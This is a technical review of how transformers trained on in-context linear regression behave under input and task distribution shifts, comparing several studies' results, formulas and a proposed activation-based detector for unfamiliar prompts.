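The input-restricted network may have failed in B because training never changed how its first layer maps directions in B. This layer multiplies the 20-dimensional input x by a matrix E to produce 256 numbers for the later layers. In plain gradient descent, a single input changes E by an amount proportional to g xᵀ, where g is a list of 256 numbers that depends on the error. Every row of this change is a multiple of x. If all training inputs lie in A, the rows of E change only along A, and E still maps directions in B as it did at random initialization. The later layers were never trained on the outputs E produces for inputs from B, so their predictions there could be badly wrong even if they performed least squares perfectly on inputs from A.

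The actual training differed from this picture in several ways. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that divides each entry of an update by the typical size of that entry's gradients. Suppose all inputs lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1). Each row of the gradient is then a multiple of (2, 1), but the rescaling makes its two entries about equal, and (1, 1) is not on the line. So the response of E to B changes during training, but nothing steers it towards useful values.

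The answers also pass through E. Each enters as a list of twenty numbers, the answer followed by nineteen zeros, so the network learns to read the first coordinate axis, which usually lies partly in B. Hill and colleagues also adopted the curriculum of Garg and colleagues, which sets some coordinates of every input to zero early in training. This usually moves an input out of A, so if the zeroing came after the projection onto A, as the paper's description implies, about 6 per cent of training included inputs with some B part. These points weaken the objection, but the B directions were still trained far less than normal.

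Untrained input directions cannot be the general explanation, because the task-restricted network received inputs from all twenty dimensions throughout training and still failed on tasks from B. Untrained input directions remain a plausible explanation for the input-restricted network, on which Hill and colleagues base most of their discussion.

### A narrower form of least squares

The task-restricted network invites a different objection, because the best possible learner would have failed too. If all task vectors lie in A, the best method is to discard the B part of every input and run least squares on the rest. This takes only ten examples, whereas OLS needs twenty. But when the task vector lies in B, the answers have no relation to the parts of the inputs that this method uses, and the formula for the blended inputs gives an error of 13.4 with t = 0. The normalised error is 1.34, which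 is worse than always predicting zero. (Turning the task subspace by less than 90° costs less, by an amount that theory gives exactly.)

Two of the paper's appendices suggest that the network learned something close to this narrower method. In one, Hill and colleagues trained further networks on task vectors from five-dimensional and fifteen-dimensional subspaces. On familiar tasks, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace. A network that treated all twenty directions alike would have needed twenty examples in every case. All the networks then did badly on task vectors from the full space. Perfect least squares within the training subspace would do badly there as well:

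| Dimensions in training | Share of a test task outside them | Normalised error of the narrow method, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.41 |

The other appendix examines the rule that the task-restricted network applies. Hill and colleagues fixed a context, collected the network's predictions for many queries, and found the coefficient vector that best reproduced them. The vector's A part had an average length of 0.35 and its B part 0.04, so the predictions depended mostly on the A part of the query. These lengths are puzzling because a typical task vector from A has a length of about 3.1, and the appendix does not specify whether the contexts came from tasks in A, in B or in both. The ratio of the two lengths is therefore more informative than either length alone.

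Hill and colleagues show that the task-restricted network doesn't perform OLS over all twenty dimensions, but they don't rule out that it performs least squares within the subspace its training tasks occupied. They describe a baseline of that kind only for blended inputs, which they tested on the input-restricted network.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on whether large general-purpose models can replace specialized ones, cites the experiments as evidence against the OLS account and calls the network's behaviour "consistent with memorization in place of algorithm execution". Memorization is too strong a word if it means storing particular tasks, because the networks solved new tasks from A and needed about as many examples as A has dimensions. They appear to have learned the subspace during training, but they still had to work out the coefficients from each prompt.

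### The gap to least squares on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues' second argument involves no shift. Even on prompts like those used in training, once there are more than enough examples, the error of OLS is several orders of magnitude lower than the network's. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not imitate the least-squares solution.

But when the answers contain no noise, any approximate method trails OLS by an enormous factor. Ridge regression, which is an algorithm, also trailed OLS by several orders of magnitude in the same comparison. The gap therefore rules out a precise implementation of OLS, but not an imprecise one.

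*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that transformers struggle with precision. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with five unknowns and twenty examples. Adding layers helped at first, but results with 32 and 64 layers differed little, and the best error was about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent, given enough steps, reached an error almost a million times smaller. They traced part of the difficulty to multiplication, which most regression algorithms use throughout. An eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply numbers still had an error of 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues also proved that one layer of softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly.

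When Liu and colleagues made the answers ten times larger than in training, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, which imprecise multiplication can't fully explain. A sound procedure with a fixed percentage of imprecision would have increased the squared error a hundredfold. They conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms. Their evidence supports Hill and colleagues on behaviour after a shift, but offers a more ordinary explanation for the gap on familiar prompts.

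Hill and colleagues also ran a test in which precision plays a smaller part. They trained an unrestricted network on noisy answers and tested it on noiseless ones. It performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both OLS and a network trained without noise. As they argue, this is further evidence that the learned method depends on the training data. But ridge regression is the best method when the coefficients follow a normal distribution and the answers contain normal noise, so the network performed like the method best suited to its training data. This is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how these networks generalize. It fits better with the view that a network learns a regression method suited to its training distribution and keeps using it when the distribution changes.

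### Whether the shifts were small

Most of these shifts are hard to call small. Moving from A to B turns every direction by 90°, the largest turn possible. Inputs from the full space have on average half their squared length outside A. In the mildest of the runs with other subspace sizes, a quarter of a typical task vector's squared length lay outside the training subspace, a tilt of 30°. Only the blends near t = 1 are small in the ordinary sense, and Hill and colleagues describe a gradual increase in error there.

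Still, a gradual increase in error can be large as a ratio. At t = 0.9, the B part makes up 1.2 per cent of an input's expected squared length. A network that ran perfect least squares on the A part would have a normalised error of 0.016, 27 times the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues measured on familiar prompts after forty examples. OLS's error would not increase. As a share of the answers, the network's error is under 2 per cent, which few users would call a large degradation.

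The claim holds up better if "small" means inconspicuous. Inputs from A and from B have the same expected squared length, and every coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that averages 0.5. The most distinctive change is in the covariances between coordinates, which keep their size but change sign because the matrices that project onto A and B add up to the identity matrix. Monitoring only the typical length of the inputs would miss the shift, but computing their covariance matrix would reveal it. The experiments therefore show that a shift can be easy to overlook and still very harmful, but they provide much weaker evidence that a shift of only a few degrees causes a large loss.

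### A warning sign in the last layer

This shift is easy to overlook, but Hill and colleagues found a possible way to detect it inside the network. For each token, or item in the prompt, the network carries a list of 256 numbers from layer to layer. The last step, called the readout, computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the final list, using fixed weights. Hill and colleagues collected the final lists for all 41 inputs in a prompt and applied the singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors is largest, in order of size.

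On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and stayed nearly the same from one prompt to the next. Hill and colleagues call this stable pair a spectral signature. On prompts from B or the full space, the size was spread over more directions, which varied between prompts. The stable pair accounted for 98.5 per cent of the length of the input-restricted network's final lists. Discarding everything else changed that network's predictions by a mean squared amount of 0.195, about 2 per cent of the mean square of the answers in A.

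To turn the signature into a test, they took reference directions from twenty pooled prompts and measured how well the top two directions of each new prompt lined up with them. They fitted a normal distribution to these two numbers on one set of familiar prompts and marked the region that should contain 95 per cent of cases. Then they checked further prompts, repeating the procedure twenty times:

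| Network | Prompts from A inside the region | Prompts from B inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Input-restricted | 94.45% | 19.39% |
| Unrestricted | 91.48% | 92.9% |

The second row is a control. The unrestricted network was trained on both subspaces, and it showed no difference between them. So the signature depends on what a network was trained on, and the geometry of prompts from B is not enough to produce it.

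An alarm based on this region would catch about 81 per cent of prompts from B and wrongly flag 5 to 6 per cent of familiar ones. Its usefulness depends on how often shifted prompts occur. If one prompt in a hundred is shifted, 10,000 prompts would set off about 81 correct alarms and 550 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. This calculation assumes the most extreme shift, from A to B. Hill and colleagues do not report how often the test catches blended inputs, where a warning would be most useful because the change is harder to see. They acknowledge that robust thresholds need further work, and suggest that the signature could prompt human review of unusual cases.

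In synthetic regression with restricted inputs, a simpler test is to project each input onto A and check what is left over. The signature would be more useful where nobody can describe the training distribution, or where the inputs look normal but the task has changed. Hill and colleagues found a similar signature in the task-restricted network.

The signature was also related to the size of the error. Across prompts from A and B, the correlation between alignment with the reference directions and average loss was −0.557. Hill and colleagues call the two highly correlated, but a correlation of this size accounts for only 31 per cent of the variation in loss. The figure is also difficult to interpret because it pools the two groups. Prompts from A have better alignment and lower loss than prompts from B, which alone would produce a correlation even if alignment did not predict loss within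 either group.

A transformer can answer correctly even when its activations are unfamiliar. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on a limited set of tasks, including a six-dimensional version of linear regression. ("Task vector" here means a direction in the network's activations, not the coefficients w.) Familiar tasks produced activations in one subspace, and new tasks produced activations in another, nearly at right angles to it. The networks could often solve the new tasks if training had included enough different ones.

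Yan and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a network cannot handle new tasks accurately if its activations stay close to the subspace for familiar tasks. Their analysis mostly concerns middle layers, while Hill and colleagues looked at the last layer, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that an alarm of this kind detects unfamiliar prompts without showing whether the network will fail on them.

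### From regression to a language model

*EigenTrack* (2025) monitors language models by computing 22 spectral features from a model's activations as it generates text, including the sizes of the leading directions and how far they depart from what random numbers would produce. A small recurrent network tracks how these features change over time and classifies the output as normal or anomalous. The test of Hill and colleagues, by contrast, needs only familiar prompts to set its region and compares each prompt with fixed reference directions.

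In a preliminary check, Hill and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, decode Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each prompt stated this number, called the shift, and gave worked examples. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines, while a shift of 4 is rare. On 150 prompts for each shift, the model decoded 43 per cent correctly with a shift of 13 and 10 per cent with a shift of 4. As expected, the leading directions of the activations were less consistent for the rarer cipher.

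The check is consistent with the regression results, but it has no equivalent of the unrestricted network. Hill and colleagues did not control the model's training text, so they infer which cipher was familiar from how common it is. A shift of 13 also has an advantage unrelated to frequency. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation, so a model that confuses the two still gets the right answer, whereas with a shift of 4 it would get the wrong one. Comparing several rare shifts, or training a model on text in which 4 is the common shift, would help separate these explanations.

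## Rotating the subspace from which tasks are drawn

Hill and colleagues rotated the task subspace by 90°. Kwon, Xu and colleagues calculated the error for smaller rotations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025; final version in AISTATS 2026). For one layer of linear attention and long prompts, the error is r·sin²θ plus the noise variance, where r is the dimension of the training subspace and θ is the rotation angle. They also proved that the added error disappears if training also draws tasks from a suitable second subspace.

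### A subspace that turns

The inputs are standard normal in all d dimensions in both training and testing, so only the tasks change. Each training task vector is a sum of r perpendicular unit vectors, each multiplied by a standard normal coefficient. Its expected squared length is r, which is also the mean square of the noiseless answers. Most of the experiments use d = 20 and r = 5.

Kwon and colleagues rotate the subspace by pairing each of the r training directions with a partner orthogonal to the whole training subspace. Each test direction is cos θ times the training direction plus sin θ times its partner, which makes all r principal angles between the training and test subspaces equal to θ. In two dimensions, if the training tasks are multiples of (1, 0) and the partner is (0, 1), a 30° rotation makes the test tasks multiples of about (0.87, 0.5).

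### Why the trained layer projects

As before, the layer averages the products of answers and inputs to get c = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, then predicts x_queryᵀ A c. It learns A from prompts with N examples each. On average c equals the task vector w, but in any one prompt it has random errors in all d directions, including those where w is always zero.

Consider one direction, and let λ be the variance of the training tasks along it. A short calculation shows that the random error of c in that direction has variance (λ + r + σ²)/N, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. To get from c to the best estimate of w, the layer should multiply this component by the signal's share of the total variance:

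a = λ / (λ + (λ + r + σ²)/N).

Inside the training subspace, λ is 1, so a = N/(N + 1 + r + σ²). With r = 5, no noise and 250 examples, a is 0.977, and it approaches 1 as prompts get longer. Outside the subspace, λ is 0, so a is 0 at every prompt length. For the training tasks, any component of c outside the subspace is error, so keeping it would make predictions worse. With long prompts, multiplying each component of c by its a therefore comes close to projecting c onto the training subspace.

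Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, had already derived the best layer for any covariance Σ of the task vectors. In the present notation it is

A = ((1 + 1/N) I + ((tr Σ + σ²)/N) Σ⁻¹)⁻¹,

which applies the multiplier a in each direction. The inverse Σ⁻¹ does not exist if some directions have no variance at all. Kwon and colleagues therefore give every direction a small extra variance ε and let it shrink to zero before they let the prompts grow.

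After the subspace rotates by θ, c converges to the new task vector w̃ in a long test prompt, and the layer predicts x_queryᵀPw̃, where P is the projection onto the training subspace. This prediction omits the part of w̃ outside that subspace, which holds a fraction sin²θ of w̃'s squared length. Because the query is standard normal, the mean squared error from this omission is the expected squared length of that part, r·sin²θ. Unpredictable noise in the query's answer adds σ², for a total of r·sin²θ + σ².

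In the two-dimensional example, the layer reduces (1.73, 1) to (1.73, 0). It still predicts correctly for the query (1, 0) but gives 0 for (0, 1), where the answer is 1. More examples don't help, although OLS would need only two.

### What each degree costs

With r = 5 and no noise, the formula gives the errors in the second and third columns. The last column applies the paper's formula for finite prompts, with 250 examples in training and testing:

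| Turn | Error, long prompts | Normalised error, long prompts | Normalised error, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 10° | 0.15 | 3% | 5.3% |
| 30° | 1.25 | 25% | 27% |
| 45° | 2.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 90° | 5 | 100% | 102% |

For small angles, the error caused by rotating the subspace grows with the square of the angle. A 5° rotation adds error equal to less than 1 per cent of the signal, a quarter of what a 10° rotation adds, so small rotations do almost no harm in absolute terms.

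The error can still grow by a large factor if it was small before the rotation. In the limit of long prompts, the error starts at zero, so any rotation increases it by an infinite factor. With 250 examples, the layer starts with an error of 2.3 per cent, and a 10° rotation slightly more than doubles it. If the same formula held for a network as accurate as Garg and colleagues' network, a 1.4° rotation would double the error and a 10° rotation would multiply it by about fifty.

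When the principal angles differ, the error is the sum of their squared sines. Turning only one of five directions by 90° removes 20 per cent of the signal, the same as turning all five by 27°.

At 90° the formula gives a normalised error of 1. Least squares within the training subspace would have an error of 1.34 in Hill and colleagues' setting, because contexts of only forty examples add error to the coefficients.

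### The same error in a GPT-2-style model

Kwon and colleagues compared the formula with a linear layer and a GPT-2-style model. They did not train the linear layer but inserted the best parameters directly, so its agreement mainly confirms the algebra. They did train the other model, which had six layers, for 100,000 steps on prompts of 120 examples. With enough examples in the test prompt, its error matched r·sin²θ as well. (Their plots divide errors by d = 20 and therefore top out at 0.25, which is a normalised error of 1.)

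The match is informative because a softmax transformer could in principle have avoided the loss. In these experiments ε was one millionth, so the training tasks extended very slightly into the other fifteen directions. The best possible method for such tasks would recover any task vector exactly from twenty noiseless examples, as OLS does. But ignoring the fifteen directions raises the normalised training error by only about three millionths, far less than the errors such networks usually make on familiar prompts. Training therefore put almost no pressure on the model to learn a method that would still work after the rotation.

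### Training on a union of subspaces

For their positive result, Kwon and colleagues drew half of the training tasks from the original subspace and half from the subspace of its partners. No training task mixed the two, so a task at 45° had zero probability density. This made the average variance one half in all 2r directions, so the best layer applies the same multiplier across the entire span, and its error no longer depends on the angle.

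The theorem also covers K perpendicular subspaces with equal shares of the training tasks. Each direction of the test subspace is a weighted sum of the matching directions of the K subspaces, using the same weights α₁ to α_K each time, with squares that add up to 1. This rule doesn't generate every r-dimensional subspace of the span. For example, it leaves out a subspace that takes some of its directions purely from the first subspace and the rest purely from the second. But a layer that treats the whole span alike handles those subspaces too, so with equal shares the conclusion also holds for the r-dimensional subspaces of the span that the theorem leaves out.

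The prompts have to be long. To keep the error within δ of the noise variance, it is enough that test prompts are at least as long as training prompts and that

N > (K(r + σ²) + 1)·r/δ − (K(r + σ²) + 1).

With K = 2, r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11 × 50 − 11 = 539, so the layer needs more than 539 examples to bring the normalised error below 2 per cent. With δ = 0.01, it needs more than 5,489. OLS would need only 20 examples, and the GPT-2-style model reached near-zero error at all angles with much shorter prompts than the linear layer.

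Broader training increases error on familiar tasks. At 250 examples, the layer trained on both subspaces has a normalised error of 4.2 per cent everywhere in their span, compared with 2.3 per cent for the narrow layer on its own subspace. The narrow layer still has the lower error for rotations of up to about 8°.

The share of training tasks drawn from each subspace also affects the error. If only a tenth come from the second subspace, the error there is 6.4 per cent with 250 examples in the prompt, and if only a hundredth do, it is 47 per cent. Both errors vanish as prompts grow longer, so the shares affect how many examples the layer needs but not the error it eventually reaches, which depends on the span of the training tasks.

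Fine-tuning can restore in-context learning by adding the missing directions. Kwon and colleagues consider LoRA, a method that keeps a network's trained parameters fixed and adds a small correction to them, built from a limited number of directions. For the linear layer, r additional directions are enough to extend a layer trained on one subspace to all 2r dimensions. In the example above, their sufficient condition requires more than 580 examples, and gradient descent found nearly the same correction as the one constructed in the proof.

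### Cosines and polynomials

The last experiments replace linear rules with curves. The input is a single number x, and each answer is a weighted sum of three fixed functions of x. These are cosines of increasing frequency in one version and the first three Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, up to scaling) in the other.

Kwon and colleagues trained one GPT-2-style model only on multiples of the first function, and another on multiples of the first, second or third, but never on a sum of them. They then tested both models on sums. The narrowly trained model's error rose as the test functions turned away from the first one, while the other model's error was low across the range of mixtures. The results were similar for cosines and polynomials.

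These curves are nonlinear in x but linear in the unknown weights. Once a network has computed the three functions of x, the regression problem is the same as before, with three coefficients. The experiments show that the pattern holds when the network has to find suitable features itself. They don't cover rules that are nonlinear in the unknown quantities, such as a wave of unknown frequency.

### Whether the new tasks are really new

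Kwon and colleagues suggest that transformers seem to generalize out of distribution when the test task actually lies in the span of the training tasks. At the optimum, the linear layer's prediction is linear in the answers, although the layer could also use their squares. Its squared error therefore involves the coefficients of w only in products of two, and the average training error depends on the tasks only through the average of those products, the matrix E[wwᵀ].

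Suppose half the training tasks lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and half on the vertical axis, so that a task on the diagonal never occurs. E[wwᵀ] is the same as for a round normal distribution with variance one half in every direction, under which diagonal tasks are ordinary, so both training sets produce the same layer. The theorem is correct, and the diagonal tasks are out-of-distribution by the usual definition, but solving them requires only what the layer would learn from the round distribution.

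In a follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the course of the layer's training also depends on zero-mean task vectors only through this matrix. They find that training is faster on a mixture of partly overlapping subspaces than on a single normal distribution spread evenly over the same span. For the linear layer, the speedup must come from the shared directions, which have a larger average variance under the mixture. Training on one normal distribution with the same uneven variances would be equally fast.

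A softmax transformer, by contrast, can respond to more than this average. From a few noiseless examples, it could identify which of two training subspaces a task belongs to and ignore the other. That would be efficient in training but would lose half the signal on a task at 45°. The GPT-2-style model showed no such loss, so this experiment is stronger evidence of generalization than the theorem.

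Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) also found failures on mixtures in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. Their transformers, trained on several classes of functions, chose the right class almost perfectly but struggled with weighted averages of functions from different classes, as one would expect from a network that selects a class and then fits within it. Even for linear rules, the right span is not always sufficient. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* when the training tasks came from too small a range of directions. The span rule therefore explains well where softmax transformers fail but only sometimes predicts where they succeed.

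### Why task shifts had seemed harmless

Zhang and colleagues had concluded that the same kind of layer tolerates task shifts easily. Their training tasks had equal variance in every direction, so they spanned the entire space and no test task could fall outside it. Both results follow from the same formula, since when λ = 1 in every direction, the multiplier a approaches 1 in every direction and the layer no longer discards anything.

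Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with five-dimensional tasks. All five variances were 1 in training, and in testing they were 1, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1 along randomly chosen axes. Although this changed the task distribution, every test task stayed within the training span, and the error approached zero as the prompts grew longer.

Training tasks can also fall between these extremes, varying a little in the neglected directions. If their variance there is 0.01, compared with about 1 in the main five, a layer trained on prompts of 250 examples multiplies those directions by 0.32. Its normalised error is 46 per cent on long test prompts with tasks turned by 90°. With 2,500 examples per training prompt, the multiplier rises to 0.83 and the error falls to 3 per cent. The r·sin²θ formula is therefore exact only if the training tasks have no variance outside the subspace, and close to exact if that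 variance is too small to detect from prompts of the training length.

Angles alone cannot describe such cases. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the layer's error for any pair of training and test covariances, in the limit of many dimensions, in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. As a simplified guide, they suggest dividing the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averaging the results, so that a direction that was weak in training but strong in the test counts heavily. Their full measure also accounts for a limited number of training tasks. Adding more distinct tasks lowered the error when the test resembled training, but could raise it when the test concentrated on directions that were weak in training, because the layer adapted more closely to the strong ones. They report that the measure also predicts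 the errors of nonlinear transformers.

Rotating the inputs increases error far more than rotating the tasks. A layer learns to amplify directions in which the training inputs vary little, but to shrink directions in which the training tasks vary little. Kwon and colleagues show that after the inputs rotate by an angle θ, the error for long prompts contains a term of about r·sin²θ/ε², where ε is the input variance outside the training subspace. If ε is 0.01, a 10° rotation of the inputs produces an error about 300 times the mean square of the answers, compared with 3 per cent of the mean square for the same rotation of the task subspace.

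## Training on tasks from one region of directions

Goddard, Smith, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab trained networks on tasks that varied along all ten dimensions (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ICML 2025), whereas the experiments with rotated subspaces left some directions out of training altogether. In the narrower training sets, the tasks all pointed roughly the same way. Most networks trained on these sets failed on tasks that pointed elsewhere, although under the span rule they should cope with any task.

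### A cap on a sphere

Every task vector in the study has length 1, so it ends on the surface of a sphere. Goddard and colleagues fixed one direction v and drew the training tasks evenly from directions within an angle φ of it. If v points to the north pole of a globe, φ = 15° gives a small polar cap, 90° gives the northern hemisphere and 180° gives the whole surface. The test tasks came from bands 5° wide at chosen angles from v. The last band, from 175° to 180°, surrounds the south pole, where every task is close to −v and the correct answers are nearly the reverse of those for v.

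The inputs were standard normal in ten dimensions, and the model was a GPT-2-style network with ten layers. Each prompt held fifty inputs, so the model had 49 solved examples for its final prediction, while OLS needs only ten. The task vectors have length 1, so the correct answers have a mean square of 1 and the raw error equals the normalised error.

Most of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a cap of a given angle covers a different share of it than of a globe. A 45° cap covers 0.75 per cent of the ten-dimensional sphere, compared with 15 per cent of a globe, and a 120° cap covers 94 per cent, compared with 75 per cent.

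### The change near 120°

Goddard and colleagues trained twelve networks, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Networks trained with φ below about 120° did well on new tasks from their own cap and badly on tasks outside it. When φ was about 120° or more, the error was low in every band, including the one at the south pole, and differed little between bands. A second set of networks, with new starting parameters and new tasks, gave the same result.

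Goddard and colleagues found that networks began to handle directions outside the training cap when the cap reached about 120°, in both three and ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cap of that size covers about 94 per cent of all directions, which makes the result sound less impressive, but in three dimensions it leaves out a quarter of the sphere. The threshold did not move when they used two or three layers instead of ten.

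Noise in the answers did move the change, to about 135° at a noise variance of 0.25. The change came at about the same angle when the network sorted inputs into two classes instead of predicting a number. In another experiment, where the inputs came from a cap but the tasks covered the whole sphere, the change came near 105° but was much less clear.

Networks trained on caps of 45° or more already showed what the paper calls nontrivial generalization. Near the south pole, their error was lower than that of an ideal learner that knows which cap the tasks come from. This is a low bar, because that learner's error there is about 3 for a 45° cap, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The same networks also solved tasks shorter than any in training, provided their directions were within the cap.

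### The number of tasks and the width of the cap

Earlier work had varied the number of training tasks without restricting their directions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed list of task vectors from the standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, trained a network only on that list, and tested it on new vectors from the same distribution. A short list still left large gaps between the training vectors.

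When only the listed tasks can occur, the best strategy is to average them, weighting each by exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the noise variance, here 0.25. Suppose the list contains only (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a new task produces the example (1, 0) → −2. The first listed task predicts 2, an error of 4, while the second predicts 0, an error of 2. Their weights are e⁻³² and e⁻⁸, so the second gets nearly all the weight. If the query is (1, 0) again, a learner using this strategy predicts approximately 0, even though the example indicates that the answer is about −2.

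The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like this learner and failed on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks did better than the learner on new tasks and came closer to ridge regression, the best method for the full normal distribution.

Further training on the same list of tasks made a network more like the learner that knows the list when the list was shorter than a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, further training made the network more like ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher error on the listed tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. That growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover a sphere, which grows exponentially with the sphere's dimension.

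Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, four for each combination of twelve cap angles and ten training-list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks. They tested each network in its own cap and near the south pole, divided each error by the largest one possible, and counted anything under 0.01 as success. At the south pole the largest possible error is 4, the squared distance between two opposite vectors of length 1, so a network could succeed with an error of almost 0.04 before the division.

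The resulting map has three regimes. Networks trained on too few tasks failed both within their training cap and at the south pole, which the paper attributes to the networks storing the training tasks in their parameters. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only within that cap, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap also succeeded at the south pole. The boundary of success at the south pole runs diagonally across the map, so the outcome there depends on both the number of tasks and the width of the cap. Training on few tasks spread over a wide cap gave poor results even within the cap, perhaps because the tasks were too far apart.

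### What a narrow network gains

Specializing in the training cap makes a network less accurate on tasks outside it, but this doesn't raise the training loss because training includes no such tasks. In return, the network can make a good guess before it has seen any examples. If all tasks lie within 15° of v, a network that ignores the context and uses the average training task for every query has an error of only 0.055. OLS doesn't use the cap, so its expected error after k noiseless examples is still 1 − k/10, and it needs all ten examples to beat that network.

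| Cap angle | Share of all directions | Error of the average task, no examples | Examples OLS needs to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.00007% | 0.055 | 10 |
| 45° | 0.75% | 0.42 | 6 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.93 | 1 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.999 | 1 |

The experimental results match this calculation. On tasks from their own caps, the networks trained on narrow caps beat OLS when given few examples. With many examples, the network trained at 15° did worse than OLS. The networks trained at 120° and above performed much like OLS at every context length, except that their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten examples.

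Specialization may end because knowing a wide cap reduces error too little to affect training much, but the size of that reduction can't determine the angle at which specialization ends. That angle is near 120° in both three and ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, knowing a 120° cap lowers the error of the first guess by only about a tenth of a per cent (last row). In three, it lowers the error by 6 per cent, about as much as knowing a 90° cap does in ten.

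Knowing the cap is more useful when the examples are noisy, because some uncertainty about the task then remains at every context length, and the cap helps reduce it. Ten examples without noise determine the task, so the cap adds nothing further. This may be why training with noise has to cover a wider cap before the network generalizes, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Why an ideal learner fails outside the cap

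Failure outside the cap looks like a defect, but the best possible learner for the training distribution would fail there too. The argument, which Goddard and colleagues adapt from Raventós and colleagues, has four premises:

1. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible answers, each weighted by its probability given the context.
2. For a linear rule, this average equals ŵ·x_query, where ŵ is the average of all possible task vectors with the same weighting.
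3. The probability of a task given the context is proportional to its probability in training (the prior) multiplied by how well it fits the examples. A task with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever the examples are.
4. Every task outside the cap has a prior probability of zero.

It follows that ŵ is an average of vectors from the cap, and no such average can equal a task of length 1 outside it. For a learner that is certain of its prior, failure there is correct behaviour. If the examples point to a task outside the cap, the learner has to treat the mismatch as noise and settle for the training task that fits least badly. (With no noise at all, no training task fits, and the third premise gives no answer.)

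Goddard and colleagues write that ŵ must itself lie in the cap, which is slightly too strong. An average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so ŵ can sink below the surface of the sphere and come somewhat closer to the target. The table gives the error for a task at 175° under both assumptions:

| Cap angle | Error of the nearest training task | Lowest error of any average of training tasks |
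|---|---|---|
| 15° | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| 45° | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| 90° | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Even with the correction, the ideal learner trained on a 120° cap would have an error of at least 0.25 near the south pole, while the real network did about as well there as in the training cap. So the network is not the ideal learner for its training tasks, and it generalizes because of that difference. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would make an ideal learner behave like their networks.

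The difference may be very small on the prompts used in training. With a 120° cap and ten or more noiseless examples, OLS and the ideal learner both predict perfectly, so their training errors are the same. Their predictions differ only on prompts that never occur in training. The networks of Raventós and colleagues departed from the ideal in a stronger sense, because beyond the threshold their training error was measurably higher than that of the learner given the list.

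### A proof of robustness inside the training region

Ma, Wang and Samworth proved in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (October 2025) that a transformer can keep its accuracy when the test tasks follow a different distribution from the training tasks, which appears to contradict these failures. The tasks in their theorems are curves of varying smoothness, not straight-line rules. The network trains on a mixture of smooth and rough curves, while the test curves all come from one level of smoothness, possibly with some curves favoured over others.

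Their bound concerns the error that remains after subtracting the unavoidable noise. It is at most

4R·√((χ² + 1)·E) + 2B.

Here R is the largest possible size of a correct answer before noise, E is how much the network's error exceeds the ideal learner's on the training distribution, and B is the ideal learner's error on the test tasks, also without noise. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift, and 1 + χ² is the average, over the test tasks, of how many times as common each task is in the test as in training. If the test draws evenly from one hundredth of an evenly covered training region, this average is 100, and the first term is ten times what it would be without a shift.

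For any finite shift, a large enough network trained on enough data can make E small enough that the first term is negligible. The error then depends mainly on B, which falls as the context grows. Ma and colleagues prove that B falls at the best possible rate, even compared with a method designed for the test distribution.

The guarantee holds only if training finds the parameters with the lowest possible training error, which ordinary training does not ensure. A larger shift also requires a larger network and more data. Most importantly, every test task must lie in the region that training covered. For a task outside that region, the ratio of test to training probability is infinite, and so is the bound. Ma and colleagues therefore list such a shift among the cases in which further training may still help.

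The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for a network trained on a 15° cap and tested at the south pole. The bound can also be very loose when the test directions lie inside the training region. For a network trained on the entire sphere and tested only in the band around the south pole, χ² + 1 is about 27 billion, and its square root is about 160,000. Yet the network that Goddard and colleagues trained on the entire sphere performed well in that band.

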